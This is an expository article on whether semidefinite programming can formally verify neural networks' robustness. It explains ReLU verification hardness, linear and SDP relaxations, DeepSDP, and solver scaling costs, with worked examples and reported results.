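# Can semidefinite programming verify modern neural networks? The scalability of formal safety guarantees for deep models

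## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

Verifying a neural network means proving that its output satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing checks only finitely many of these inputs, so it can miss adversarial examples, such as images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give a different answer. Many defenses against adversarial examples seemed to work until someone invented a new attack. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives this history as a reason to seek guarantees rather than rely on the failure of known attacks.

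One early proof concerned ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that fit into 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

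Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, yields some of the tightest proofs of this kind, but it takes a lot of computation. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit for the usual semidefinite verifiers at about 10,000 neurons.

### The network, the specification and the margin

A feedforward ReLU network is a chain of layers. Layer $k$ multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and replaces every negative entry by zero:

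$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)}x^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad x^{(k)} = \max(0,\, z^{(k)}).$$

The function max(0, z) is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), and each entry that passes through one is a neuron. The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one score $f_j(x)$ for each class $j$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which stay fixed during verification.

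A specification consists of a set of allowed inputs and a property that the output must have for all of them. For ACAS Xu, the set might be every encounter with a distant, slow intruder. For image classifiers, it is nearly always a ball around one correctly labeled image $\hat{x}$, and the property is that the label does not change. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lets every pixel change by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. In two dimensions, these balls are a square and a disc. An MNIST image (a handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels) has 784 pixels, so a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 lies at a Euclidean distance of √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 from the center, while the ℓ2 ball of the same radius extends only 0.1.

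Verification then becomes an optimization problem, which Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, write in roughly this form. For the correct class $y$ and a rival class $j$, find

$$m_j = \min_{x \in B(\hat{x},\,\varepsilon)} \; f_y(x) - f_j(x).$$

The robustness margin $m_j$ is the smallest lead that the correct class has over rival class $j$ anywhere in the ball. If $m_j$ is positive for every rival, no allowed change can alter the prediction. With ten classes, there are nine margins to compute for each image.

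The margin at any single input in the ball is an upper bound on the minimum margin over the ball, and attacks provide bounds of this kind. A proof needs a lower bound, and any lower bound above zero is enough, even if it is far from the true minimum.

### What a verifier's answer means

A sound verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier, given enough time, settles every case with either a proof or an input that breaks the specification. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete because they compute only a lower bound on the margin. Li and colleagues point out that when this bound is negative, the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that an attack exists, and showing that a network is unsafe requires an input that breaks the specification.

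In practice, complete verifiers also leave some cases undecided because their running time is limited. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verification programs, sets a time limit for each problem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. One wrong answer therefore cancels fifteen correct ones, which is a fair indication of how much the field values soundness.

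### Why exact answers are expensive

The kink in the ReLU makes the problem hard. Suppose a verifier has bounds $l$ and $u$ on a neuron's input $z$ that hold for every allowed network input. If $l \geq 0$, the neuron passes $z$ through unchanged, and if $u \leq 0$, it always outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable and behaves as a linear function. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable and could do either, depending on the network input.

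Once a verifier has fixed the case of every unstable neuron, the network is an affine map, and minimizing the margin over an ℓ∞ ball is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But U unstable neurons have up to 2^U combinations of cases (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025), which is about a thousand for ten neurons and about 10^90 for three hundred.

Could some cleverer method avoid the doubling? Probably not in general. Katz and colleagues argued that the question "does some allowed input break the specification?" is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In the 3-SAT problem one has to choose true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. Write true as 1 and false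 as 0. A single ReLU then computes a clause:

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is true and 0 if none is. Add up the outputs for all n clauses, and the sum reaches n only if every clause holds. A program that could always decide quickly whether the network can output n would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The published proof had two gaps. Inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs an extra piece to keep each one near 0 or 1, but the piece Katz and colleagues used also allows 0.5. They also showed that one can check a guessed input quickly, but not that the input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) closes both gaps. Instead of guessing the input, Sälzer and Lange guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive, then use a linear program to check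 whether a matching input exists. They also strengthen the result by showing that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every network, even after Gaussian noise of size 2^−11 is added to every weight and bias. This worst-case hardness therefore does not depend on weights being tuned so precisely that a little noise would make verification easy. The theorem does not cover typical trained networks, which may well be easier to verify.

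The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, but Reluplex never had to nest nearly that many splits. The average depth was between 21 and 69 for the properties it settled. One property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, still took about 394,500 seconds in total over 41 networks, or about 2.7 hours per network, with 1.5 million splits. Reluplex ran out of time on four more networks.

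### The triangle relaxation

The usual way out is relaxation: replace the problem by an easier one that allows everything the network can do and a little more. The minimum of the easier problem can only be lower, so it is a safe bound. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced the standard linear version. For an unstable neuron with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$, the output $a = \max(0, z)$ gives way to any value that satisfies

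$$a \geq 0, \qquad a \geq z, \qquad a \leq \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

On a plot of $a$ against $z$, the ReLU is a bent line, and these three inequalities define the triangle between it and the straight line joining its endpoints. This triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the bent line. All three constraints are linear, so the whole network becomes one linear program, with no cases to enumerate.

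A network with a single neuron illustrates the drawback. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its neuron computes $a = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$. The correct class leads its rival by $1.5 + x_1 - a$, where $x_1$ reaches the output by a direct connection. The image is the point (0, 0), where the lead is 1.5, and the allowed inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around it. The neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the neuron is unstable.

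The network is robust because its true margin is 0.5, reached for instance at (−1, 1), where the neuron outputs 0. But the triangle relaxation requires only that $a \leq (x_1 + x_2 + 2)/2$, which allows $a = 1$ at (−1, 1). The relaxed lead there is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the proof fails even though no attack exists.

Splitting the neuron into its two cases removes the relaxation error. If the neuron is inactive, the lead is $1.5 + x_1$, and if it is active, the lead is $1.5 - x_2$. Both are at least 0.5, so the network is robust on this ball. Most complete verifiers are built on branch and bound, which applies this step repeatedly. The triangle relaxation can also succeed without splitting if the ball is smaller. For radius ε, the true margin in this example is 1.5 − ε and the triangle's bound is 1.5 − 2ε, so the triangle can certify only radii below 0.75, although the network is robust for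 every radius below 1.5.

Real networks show gaps of a similar size. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best bounds that this layer-by-layer style of relaxation can give, on classifiers for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The smallest successful attacks they found were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius that the relaxation could certify. Some of that gap may exist because attacks can miss the nearest adversarial example. But they also compared the bounds with exact answers where they could compute them, and concluded that progress would require something other than better triangles. The barrier does not apply to semidefinite relaxation, because it constrains neurons jointly.

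### How to measure success

Most comparisons rest on verified accuracy, the projected gradient descent (PGD) upper bound, and the time per input. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. PGD is an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball of allowed perturbations. A sound verifier cannot prove an input robust if PGD breaks it, so the share of inputs that survive the attack is an upper bound on verified accuracy. Time per input depends on the hardware as well as the verifier.

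Chiu and colleagues report all three for a small MNIST network under ℓ2 changes of up to 1.0. The PGD attack failed on 54% of 200 images, so no method could verify more than that. α-CROWN, a fast program that propagates linear bounds through the network, verified 1.5% of the images at 1.2 seconds each. A full semidefinite relaxation verified 53% but took about 0.3 hours per image. With a sample of 200 images, a figure near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences between papers mean little.

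If a complete verifier finishes in time, it either finds an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation or proves that none exists. For one MNIST classifier and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none.

### Why neurons count for more than parameters

The number of neurons is a better guide to how hard a network is to verify than the number of parameters, the usual measure of size, and the number of unstable neurons is better still. A network without nonlinear neurons is an affine map however many parameters it has, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that verifying it takes only linear programming. (This assumes that the parameters are known exactly. If each may vary within a small range, the same networks become very hard to verify.) Sälzer and Lange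 showed that verification takes polynomial time for any family of networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. Extra parameters add arithmetic to each step without multiplying the number of cases to check.

This explains how Tjeng and colleagues could verify properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs in 2017. Most of the neurons were stable, so they didn't have to check 2^100,000 cases, which would have been infeasible. In a smaller MNIST classifier they had trained to be easier to verify, about 121 of 4,804 ReLUs were unstable for a typical image, and verification took 3.5 seconds on average. Ordinary training doesn't make networks easier to verify in this way, and larger balls make more neurons unstable.

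The networks that people would like to verify differ enormously in size:

| Network | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one of 45 control networks | 300 | about 13,000 |
| ConvLarge, a CIFAR-10 image classifier | about 65,000 | 2.47 million |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | about 4.7 million per token | 175 billion |

The figure for GPT-3 comes from its published design of 96 layers with 49,152 feedforward neurons each. It leaves out the attention mechanism, which also has nonlinear steps. A language model applies these neurons separately to each token, which is a word or piece of a word. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a verifier would have to handle about 4.7 billion neuron values, roughly 70,000 times as many as in the image classifier.

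## How does a semidefinite relaxation work, and when is it tighter than a linear one?

The triangle relaxation bounds each neuron separately, so it permits combinations of neuron values that no single input can produce. A semidefinite relaxation also tracks products of these values, which tie the neurons to one another and to the inputs. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a version that works for any number of layers. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) still uses the same constraints and describes the relaxation as among the tightest known.

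### From a ReLU to a matrix

Write $x$ for the number that enters a ReLU and $z$ for the number that leaves it. Then $z = \max(0, x)$ holds exactly when

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge x, \qquad z(z - x) = 0.$$

The equation forces $z$ to equal either 0 or $x$, and the inequalities require it to be the larger of the two, so this step is exact. The bounds $l \le x \le u$ can be written similarly as $(x-l)(x-u) \le 0$, which expands to $x^2 \le (l+u)x - lu$.

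The only nonlinear terms left are products of two values. Raghunathan and colleagues collect them all in one matrix, which they get by multiplying the column $v = (1, x, z)$ by its own transpose:

$$P = vv^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & x & z \\ x & x^2 & xz \\ z & xz & z^2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Write $P[x]$ for the entry that holds $x$, $P[xz]$ for the entry that holds $xz$, and so on. Every constraint is then linear in the entries of $P$:

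$$P[z] \ge 0, \quad P[z] \ge P[x], \quad P[z^2] = P[xz], \quad P[x^2] \le (l+u)P[x] - lu, \quad P[1] = 1.$$

The only difficult constraint left is that $P$ must equal a single column times its transpose, and so have rank one. Such matrices do not form a convex set, since the average of two of them usually has rank two. The relaxation requires only that $P$ be positive semidefinite (PSD), meaning symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Every matrix $vv^\top$ is PSD, so the relaxation is valid. The resulting problem is a semidefinite program (SDP), which optimizes a linear function of a PSD matrix under linear constraints.

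For a whole network, $v$ lists the number 1, every input and every neuron's output. The value entering a neuron is a weighted sum of entries from the previous layer, so the constraints stay linear in $P$. For a network with 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons, $P$ has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries. If the optimal $P$ has rank one, the relaxation is exact, and the first column of $P$ contains the worst-case input.

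### Vectors in place of numbers

A matrix is PSD exactly when its entries are the dot products of some list of vectors, so the relaxation in effect replaces each number with a vector. The number 1 becomes a vector $\vec e$ of length one, and $x$ and $z$ become vectors $\vec x$ and $\vec z$. The entry $P[x]$ is the dot product $\vec x \cdot \vec e$, which measures how far $\vec x$ extends along $\vec e$, and $P[x^2]$ is the squared length of $\vec x$. In a real network, all the vectors lie along $\vec e$ and the matrix has rank one. The relaxation also lets them point in other directions.

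The ReLU equation becomes $\vec z \cdot (\vec z - \vec x) = 0$, a right angle between $\vec z$ and $\vec z - \vec x$. By Thales' theorem, the tip of $\vec z$ then lies on the sphere that has $\vec x$ as a diameter. This sphere has its center at $\vec x/2$ and a radius of half the length of $\vec x$, so

$$\vec z \cdot \vec e \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\vec x \cdot \vec e + \|\vec x\|\right).$$

If $\vec x$ lies along the axis, in either direction, the right-hand side is exactly max(0, x). Any excess comes from the part of $\vec x$ that points off the axis. Limiting the length of $\vec x$ therefore tightens the relaxation. The bounds $l$ and $u$ do this by capping $\|\vec x\|^2$ at $(l+u)\,\vec x \cdot \vec e - lu$.

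For one neuron on its own, the cap and the inequality together allow outputs up to

$$z \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x + \sqrt{(l+u)x - lu}\right).$$

When $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the true output at $x = 1$ is 1, the triangle allows up to 1.5, and the SDP allows up to 1.62. For a single ReLU, the SDP cannot be tighter than the triangle, because the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. The two are equally tight when the range is symmetric around zero.

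### Two neurons that share their inputs

The order changes when several neurons depend on the same inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, each between −ε and ε, and two neurons:

$$z_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2).$$

The task is to maximize $z_1 + z_2$. Depending on which neurons are active, this sum equals 0, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ or $2x_1$. None of these can exceed 2ε, and the input (ε, 0) gives exactly 2ε, so that is the true maximum.

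In the linear relaxation, the value entering each neuron ranges from −2ε to 2ε, so the upper side of each triangle has slope one half. Adding the two upper limits gives

$$z_1 + z_2 \;\le\; \frac{(x_1 + x_2) + 2\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 2\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; x_1 + 2\varepsilon \;\le\; 3\varepsilon.$$

The relaxation attains 3ε at the input (ε, 0), where it lets both neurons output 1.5ε although each really outputs ε.

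In the SDP, the input bounds say that $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ have length at most ε. Applying the sphere inequality to both neurons and adding up gives

$$(\vec z_1 + \vec z_2) \cdot \vec e \;\le\; \vec x_1 \cdot \vec e + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\vec x_1 + \vec x_2\| + \|\vec x_1 - \vec x_2\|\right).$$

The term $\vec x_1 \cdot \vec e$ is at most ε. The two lengths in the bracket are the diagonals of a parallelogram, and the parallelogram law limits them jointly:

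$$\|\vec x_1 + \vec x_2\|^2 + \|\vec x_1 - \vec x_2\|^2 = 2\|\vec x_1\|^2 + 2\|\vec x_2\|^2 \le 4\varepsilon^2.$$

Under this limit their sum is largest when they are equal, at √2ε each. The whole bound is therefore (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. The SDP attains it when $\vec x_1$ has length ε along the axis and $\vec x_2$ has length ε at a right angle to it. For ε = 1, with rows and columns in the order 1, $x_1$, $x_2$, $z_1$, $z_2$, the optimal matrix is approximately

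$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 1.21 & 1.21 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 1.21 & 1.21 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 1.21 & 1.21 & 0.5 & 1.71 & 1.21 \\ 1.21 & 1.21 & -0.5 & 1.21 & 1.71 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The relaxation's solution matrix has rank two. Its entry for $x_2$ is 0 while its entry for $x_2^2$ is 1, which is impossible for any real number. This mismatch causes the remaining error of 0.41ε.

The sphere inequality would give the linear bound of 3ε if both diagonals, $\vec x_1 + \vec x_2$ and $\vec x_1 - \vec x_2$, could have length 2ε at once. But the sum has length 2ε only if the two vectors are equal, and the difference only if they are opposite. The PSD condition rules out having both, which the triangle constraints cannot do.

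The same effect rescues the one-neuron network on which the triangle relaxation failed. There the lead of the correct class was $1.5 + x_1 - \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, with a true minimum of 0.5 at radius 1 and a triangle bound of −0.5. By the sphere inequality, the relaxed lead is at least

$$1.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left((\vec x_2 - \vec x_1)\cdot \vec e + \|\vec x_1 + \vec x_2\|\right) \;\ge\; 1.5 - \sqrt{2} \;\approx\; 0.09,$$

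again by the parallelogram law. This is positive, so the SDP proves the network robust without splitting any cases. It can certify radii up to 1.06, compared with 0.75 for the triangle and a true limit of 1.5. The network has only one neuron, but $x_1$ also reaches the output directly, so there are still two quantities that depend on the same input.

### How large the gap can get

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for random weights, the gap between the linear and SDP bounds grows with dimension. Their network has $d$ inputs between −1 and 1 and one layer of $m$ ReLUs, with every weight drawn at random from {−1, +1}, and the goal is to bound the maximum sum of the outputs. The linear bound is always at least $md/2$. With probability at least $1 - e^{-(d+m)}$, the SDP bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$. If $m = d$, the linear bound is larger by a factor that grows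 like $\sqrt d$.

For the linear part, look at the all-zero input. Every neuron then receives 0, but the value it receives could lie anywhere between $-d$ and $d$, so the triangle permits an output of $d/2$ from each of the $m$ neurons at once. For the SDP, let $\|W\|$ be the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches a vector, and add up the ReLU equations of all the neurons:

$$\sum_i \|\vec z_i\|^2 = \sum_i \vec z_i \cdot \Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\,\vec x_j\Big) \;\le\; \|W\| \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \|\vec z_i\|^2}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \|\vec x_j\|^2}.$$

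The $d$ input arrows have length at most 1, so the last square root is at most $\sqrt d$. Dividing through gives $\sqrt{\sum_i \|\vec z_i\|^2} \le \|W\|\sqrt d$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of the $m$ outputs is at most $\sqrt{m}\,\|W\|\sqrt{d}$. For a random sign matrix, $\|W\|$ is close to $\sqrt m + \sqrt d$, so this bound is close to $\sqrt{md}\,(\sqrt m + \sqrt d)$.

With 784 inputs and 784 neurons, the linear bound is at least 307,000 and the SDP bound is at most about 44,000. The true maximum is at least about 8,800, because a neuron with d inputs outputs about 0.4√d on average for any fixed input of ±1s. For square layers, the SDP bound therefore grows at the same rate as the true maximum, while the linear bound grows faster. But the theorem only covers a single layer with random weights, and training can produce weights for which a linear relaxation is much tighter.

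### The results of 2018

The experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues show how much training matters. They tested three small MNIST networks on 1,000 images each, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. Two of the networks have 500 neurons in one hidden layer, and their training minimized some other certificate: a bound on the network's gradient for one and a linear relaxation for the other. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and went through adversarial training, which means training on images that a PGD attack has altered. In terms of verified accuracy, the results were:

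| Training of the network | PGD upper bound | SDP | Linear relaxation | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound | 85% | 80% | 3% | 65% |
| Linear relaxation | 82% | 80% | 78% | 7% |
| Adversarial training | 91% | 82% | 0% | not applicable |

The linear relaxation and the gradient bound were useful only on networks trained with them. The SDP worked on all three networks, and on the two trained with those methods, it beat the certificate used in training. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the linear relaxation's weakness to unstable neurons. For a typical image, 20% of hidden neurons were unstable in the network trained with the linear relaxation, compared with 75% in the one trained with the gradient bound.

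The 0% for the adversarially trained network is a less direct comparison of the relaxations. Both need bounds $l$ and $u$ on the hidden neurons, and both used interval arithmetic, which computes ranges one neuron at a time and gives loose bounds in deeper layers. Tighter bounds would have helped the linear relaxation. In the networks with one hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each neuron's input, so the difference between 3% and 80% is due to the relaxations themselves.

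Some of the images that the SDP left unverified may have been vulnerable to a stronger attack. After the PGD attack, the correct class led by 4.5 on average for the verified images, but by only 1.2 for the unverified ones.

This was among the first useful certificates for an adversarially trained network at this radius. Tjeng and colleagues obtained theirs at the same time, using an exact method. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear program took about 5.

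### Why depth makes the relaxation looser

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, analyzed when the SDP is exact for the related problem of finding the smallest change to an input that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. For a single ReLU with target 1, the relaxation is exact unless the starting input $\hat x$ is zero or negative and ρ lies between $1/(1+|\hat x|)$ and 1. For example, if $\hat x = -1$ and ρ = 0.75, the nearest suitable input is 0.25, at a distance of 1.25, but the relaxation gives a distance of only about 1.15. For one hidden layer, Zhang proved that the relaxation is exact under certain conditions on the target and ρ. For several layers, it is usually loose.

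The arrows help explain this. In the two-neuron example, $\vec x_1$ lies exactly on the axis, but neither output arrow does. A further layer would receive arrows that are too long for the values they represent, and the sphere inequality would turn this extra length into extra output. Bounds on the hidden neurons limit this effect by capping the arrows' lengths at every layer. When Raghunathan and colleagues left these bounds out, the SDP failed to verify more than 90% of the images.

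Additional constraints can tighten the relaxation. For example, ReLU outputs are never negative, so their products cannot be negative either. Doubly non-negative relaxations, such as the one in *(DNN)^2* (2026), use constraints of this kind.

### DeepSDP: searching for the proof directly

The 2018 relaxation searches for the worst behavior that the constraints permit. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) presents DeepSDP, which instead searches for a proof that the constraints imply the specification. DeepSDP comes from control theory and describes every part of the problem with quadratic constraints.

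For an input $x$ between $l$ and $u$, $(x-l)(u-x)$ is never negative, and multiplying it by any γ ≥ 0 keeps it nonnegative. For a ReLU $z = \max(x, 0)$, $z(x-z)$ is always zero, so its multiplier λ can have either sign. The expressions $z$ and $z - x$ are never negative, so their multipliers must be at least zero. The specification is written as a quadratic expression that must not be positive, such as $c^\top f(x) - d$ when proving $c^\top f(x) \le d$.

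Each expression corresponds to a symmetric matrix acting on the vector $v$ of all inputs, all neuron outputs and the number 1. DeepSDP looks for multipliers such that

$$M_{\text{in}} + M_{\text{mid}} + M_{\text{out}} \preceq 0,$$

where $M_{\text{in}}$ collects the input constraints, $M_{\text{mid}}$ the activation constraints and $M_{\text{out}}$ the specification, and where ⪯ 0 means that the sum has no positive eigenvalue. Now let $v$ hold the values that the network really computes for some allowed input. The input and activation terms, $v^\top M_{\text{in}} v$ and $v^\top M_{\text{mid}} v$, are at least zero. The total is at most zero. So $v^\top M_{\text{out}} v$ is at most zero, and the specification holds.

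A single ReLU with an input between −1 and 1 is small enough to check by hand. To prove that its output never exceeds 1, choose a multiplier of ½ for the input constraint and 1 for the ReLU equation:

$$(z - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x^2) + z(x - z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x - z)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(z - 1)^2.$$

The right-hand side is never positive. On the left, $1 - x^2$ is never negative for an allowed input, and $z(x-z)$ is zero for a ReLU, so $z - 1$ cannot be positive. For a real network, an SDP solver has to find the multipliers, but the resulting proof has the same form.

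*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) shows that DeepSDP is the dual of an SDP relaxation built from the same constraints. Any multipliers that satisfy the dual's matrix inequality give a safe bound for the original problem, so a proof does not require the best ones.

### What DeepSDP adds

DeepSDP also handles activation functions other than the ReLU. The output of tanh lies between 0 and its input, so it satisfies $z(z-x) \le 0$. This constraint is looser than the equality that holds for the ReLU, and Fazlyab and colleagues suggest tightening it by enclosing the curve in several such regions at once. Sigmoid, leaky ReLU and exponential linear units also fit the framework, because the slope between any two points on their graphs has known limits.

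The specification can be any quadratic relation between input and output. For example, one can find an ellipsoid that contains every possible output, or prove that the output's length is at most κ times the input's. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, regard this flexibility as a distinguishing advantage of SDP methods. It is useful in control, where a network often runs in a feedback loop with a physical system. Fazlyab and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to imitate a controller for a system with two state variables. With DeepSDP, they proved that if both variables start between −0.65 and 0.65, they stay in that range forever.

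The framework can also include constraints on pairs of neurons. Every neuron applies the same function, and the slope between any two points on the graph of a ReLU is between 0 and 1. Two neurons with inputs $x_i, x_j$ and outputs $z_i, z_j$ therefore satisfy

$$(z_j - z_i)\big((x_j - x_i) - (z_j - z_i)\big) \ge 0,$$

even if they are in different layers. Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with the 2018 relaxation, a linear relaxation and exact mixed-integer programming on random ReLU networks with ten inputs. The table gives the average upper bound on the output over 100 networks for each depth, so lower is better:

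| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | 2018 SDP | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | no result | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | no result | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | no result | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 |

DeepSDP's bound exceeds the exact value by 5% for one layer and 24% for two, which fits Zhang's finding about depth. DeepSDP's advantage over the 2018 relaxation grows from 1% to 18%. At five layers, the linear bound is nearly 14 times as large as DeepSDP's, but it took negligible time to compute, while DeepSDP's took 165 seconds.

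### Must the multiplier matrix be diagonal?

The multipliers form a matrix $T$, with those for single neurons on the diagonal and each pair adding entries off the diagonal. Xue and colleagues report, as a correction to DeepSDP, that only a diagonal $T$ is valid for this kind of constraint, which would rule out the pairs. They cite a counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020).

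But that counterexample concerns a different method, LipSDP, from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). LipSDP bounds how much a network can magnify a change, so it compares the network's values on two different inputs. Its pair constraint uses the difference between the changes in two neurons. Pauli and colleagues give a case where this constraint fails. The input to one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0, and the input to another rises from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1. Subtracting the second neuron's change from the first's gives 0.5 for the inputs and −1 for the outputs, so the expression that should be nonnegative is −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

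DeepSDP compares two neurons on the same network input, and there the pair constraint follows directly from the slope of the ReLU. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* that a class of non-diagonal multipliers, which includes DeepSDP's pairs, is valid in this setting. Azuma and colleagues also treat these pairs as valid. The correction is therefore necessary for LipSDP, but a DeepSDP proof that uses pairs remains sound.

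Leaving most pairs out still has a practical benefit, because a network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, each with its own multiplier. Fazlyab and colleagues saw no benefit from pairs within the same layer, but pairs across layers tightened the bounds considerably. Most pairs were redundant, though the researchers could not tell in advance which ones would help.

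## What goes wrong as the network grows?

A semidefinite verifier can fail on a large network by running out of memory or time before it has a bound, or by finishing with a bound too loose to prove anything. Faster hardware helps only with the first problem, because even a perfect solver returns the optimum of the relaxation, which may be far from the true margin.

*Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou, 2021) reports that most general-purpose SDP solvers on an ordinary computer cannot handle matrices with more than a few hundred rows and more than a few thousand constraints, even though the running time is polynomial in theory. The paper contrasts this limit with a view common in control theory since the 1990s, that a problem is as good as solved once it is written as an SDP. The MNIST network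 with 784 inputs and 350 neurons already needs a matrix with 1,135 rows.

### One iteration of an interior-point method

Solvers usually take an SDP in the form

$$\min_X\ \mathrm{tr}(CX) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{tr}(A_jX) = b_j \ \ (j = 1,\dots,m), \qquad X \succeq 0.$$

Here $X$ is the relaxation's matrix $P$, $n$ is its number of rows, and $m$ is the number of constraints. Slack variables turn the inequalities into equations.

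An interior-point method keeps $X$ strictly inside the set of PSD matrices, where every eigenvalue is positive. It adds a penalty $-\mu \log\det X$ to the objective, which grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches zero. It then lowers μ step by step, so that $X$ can approach the optimum on the boundary of the set. Each iteration takes a Newton step, which means that the solver replaces the penalized objective by a quadratic approximation and moves toward its minimum. To find the direction, it has to solve $m$ linear equations in $m$ unknowns, with coefficients such as

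$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{tr}(A_i X A_j X).$$

Computing $XA_jX$ takes about $n^3$ operations for each of the $m$ constraints. Combining the results with every $A_i$ takes $n^2$ operations for each of $m^2$ pairs, and solving the equations takes $m^3$. Together, these steps account for the time per iteration that Zheng and colleagues give for classical interior-point methods, which is proportional to $n^3m + n^2m^2 + m^3$. They give the memory required as proportional to $n^2 + m^2$.

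### Cubic, or the sixth power?

Papers on verification describe this cost as anything from cubic to the sixth power of network size. They differ mainly in what they assume about $m$:

| Number of constraints | Time per iteration | Memory | 25 minutes at 1,135 rows becomes, at 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | n³ | n² | 12 days |
| Proportional to n | n⁴ | n² | 105 days |
| Proportional to n² | n⁶ | n⁴ | 22 years |

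The last column scales up the solving time of 2018, assuming that the number of iterations stays the same and that memory suffices.

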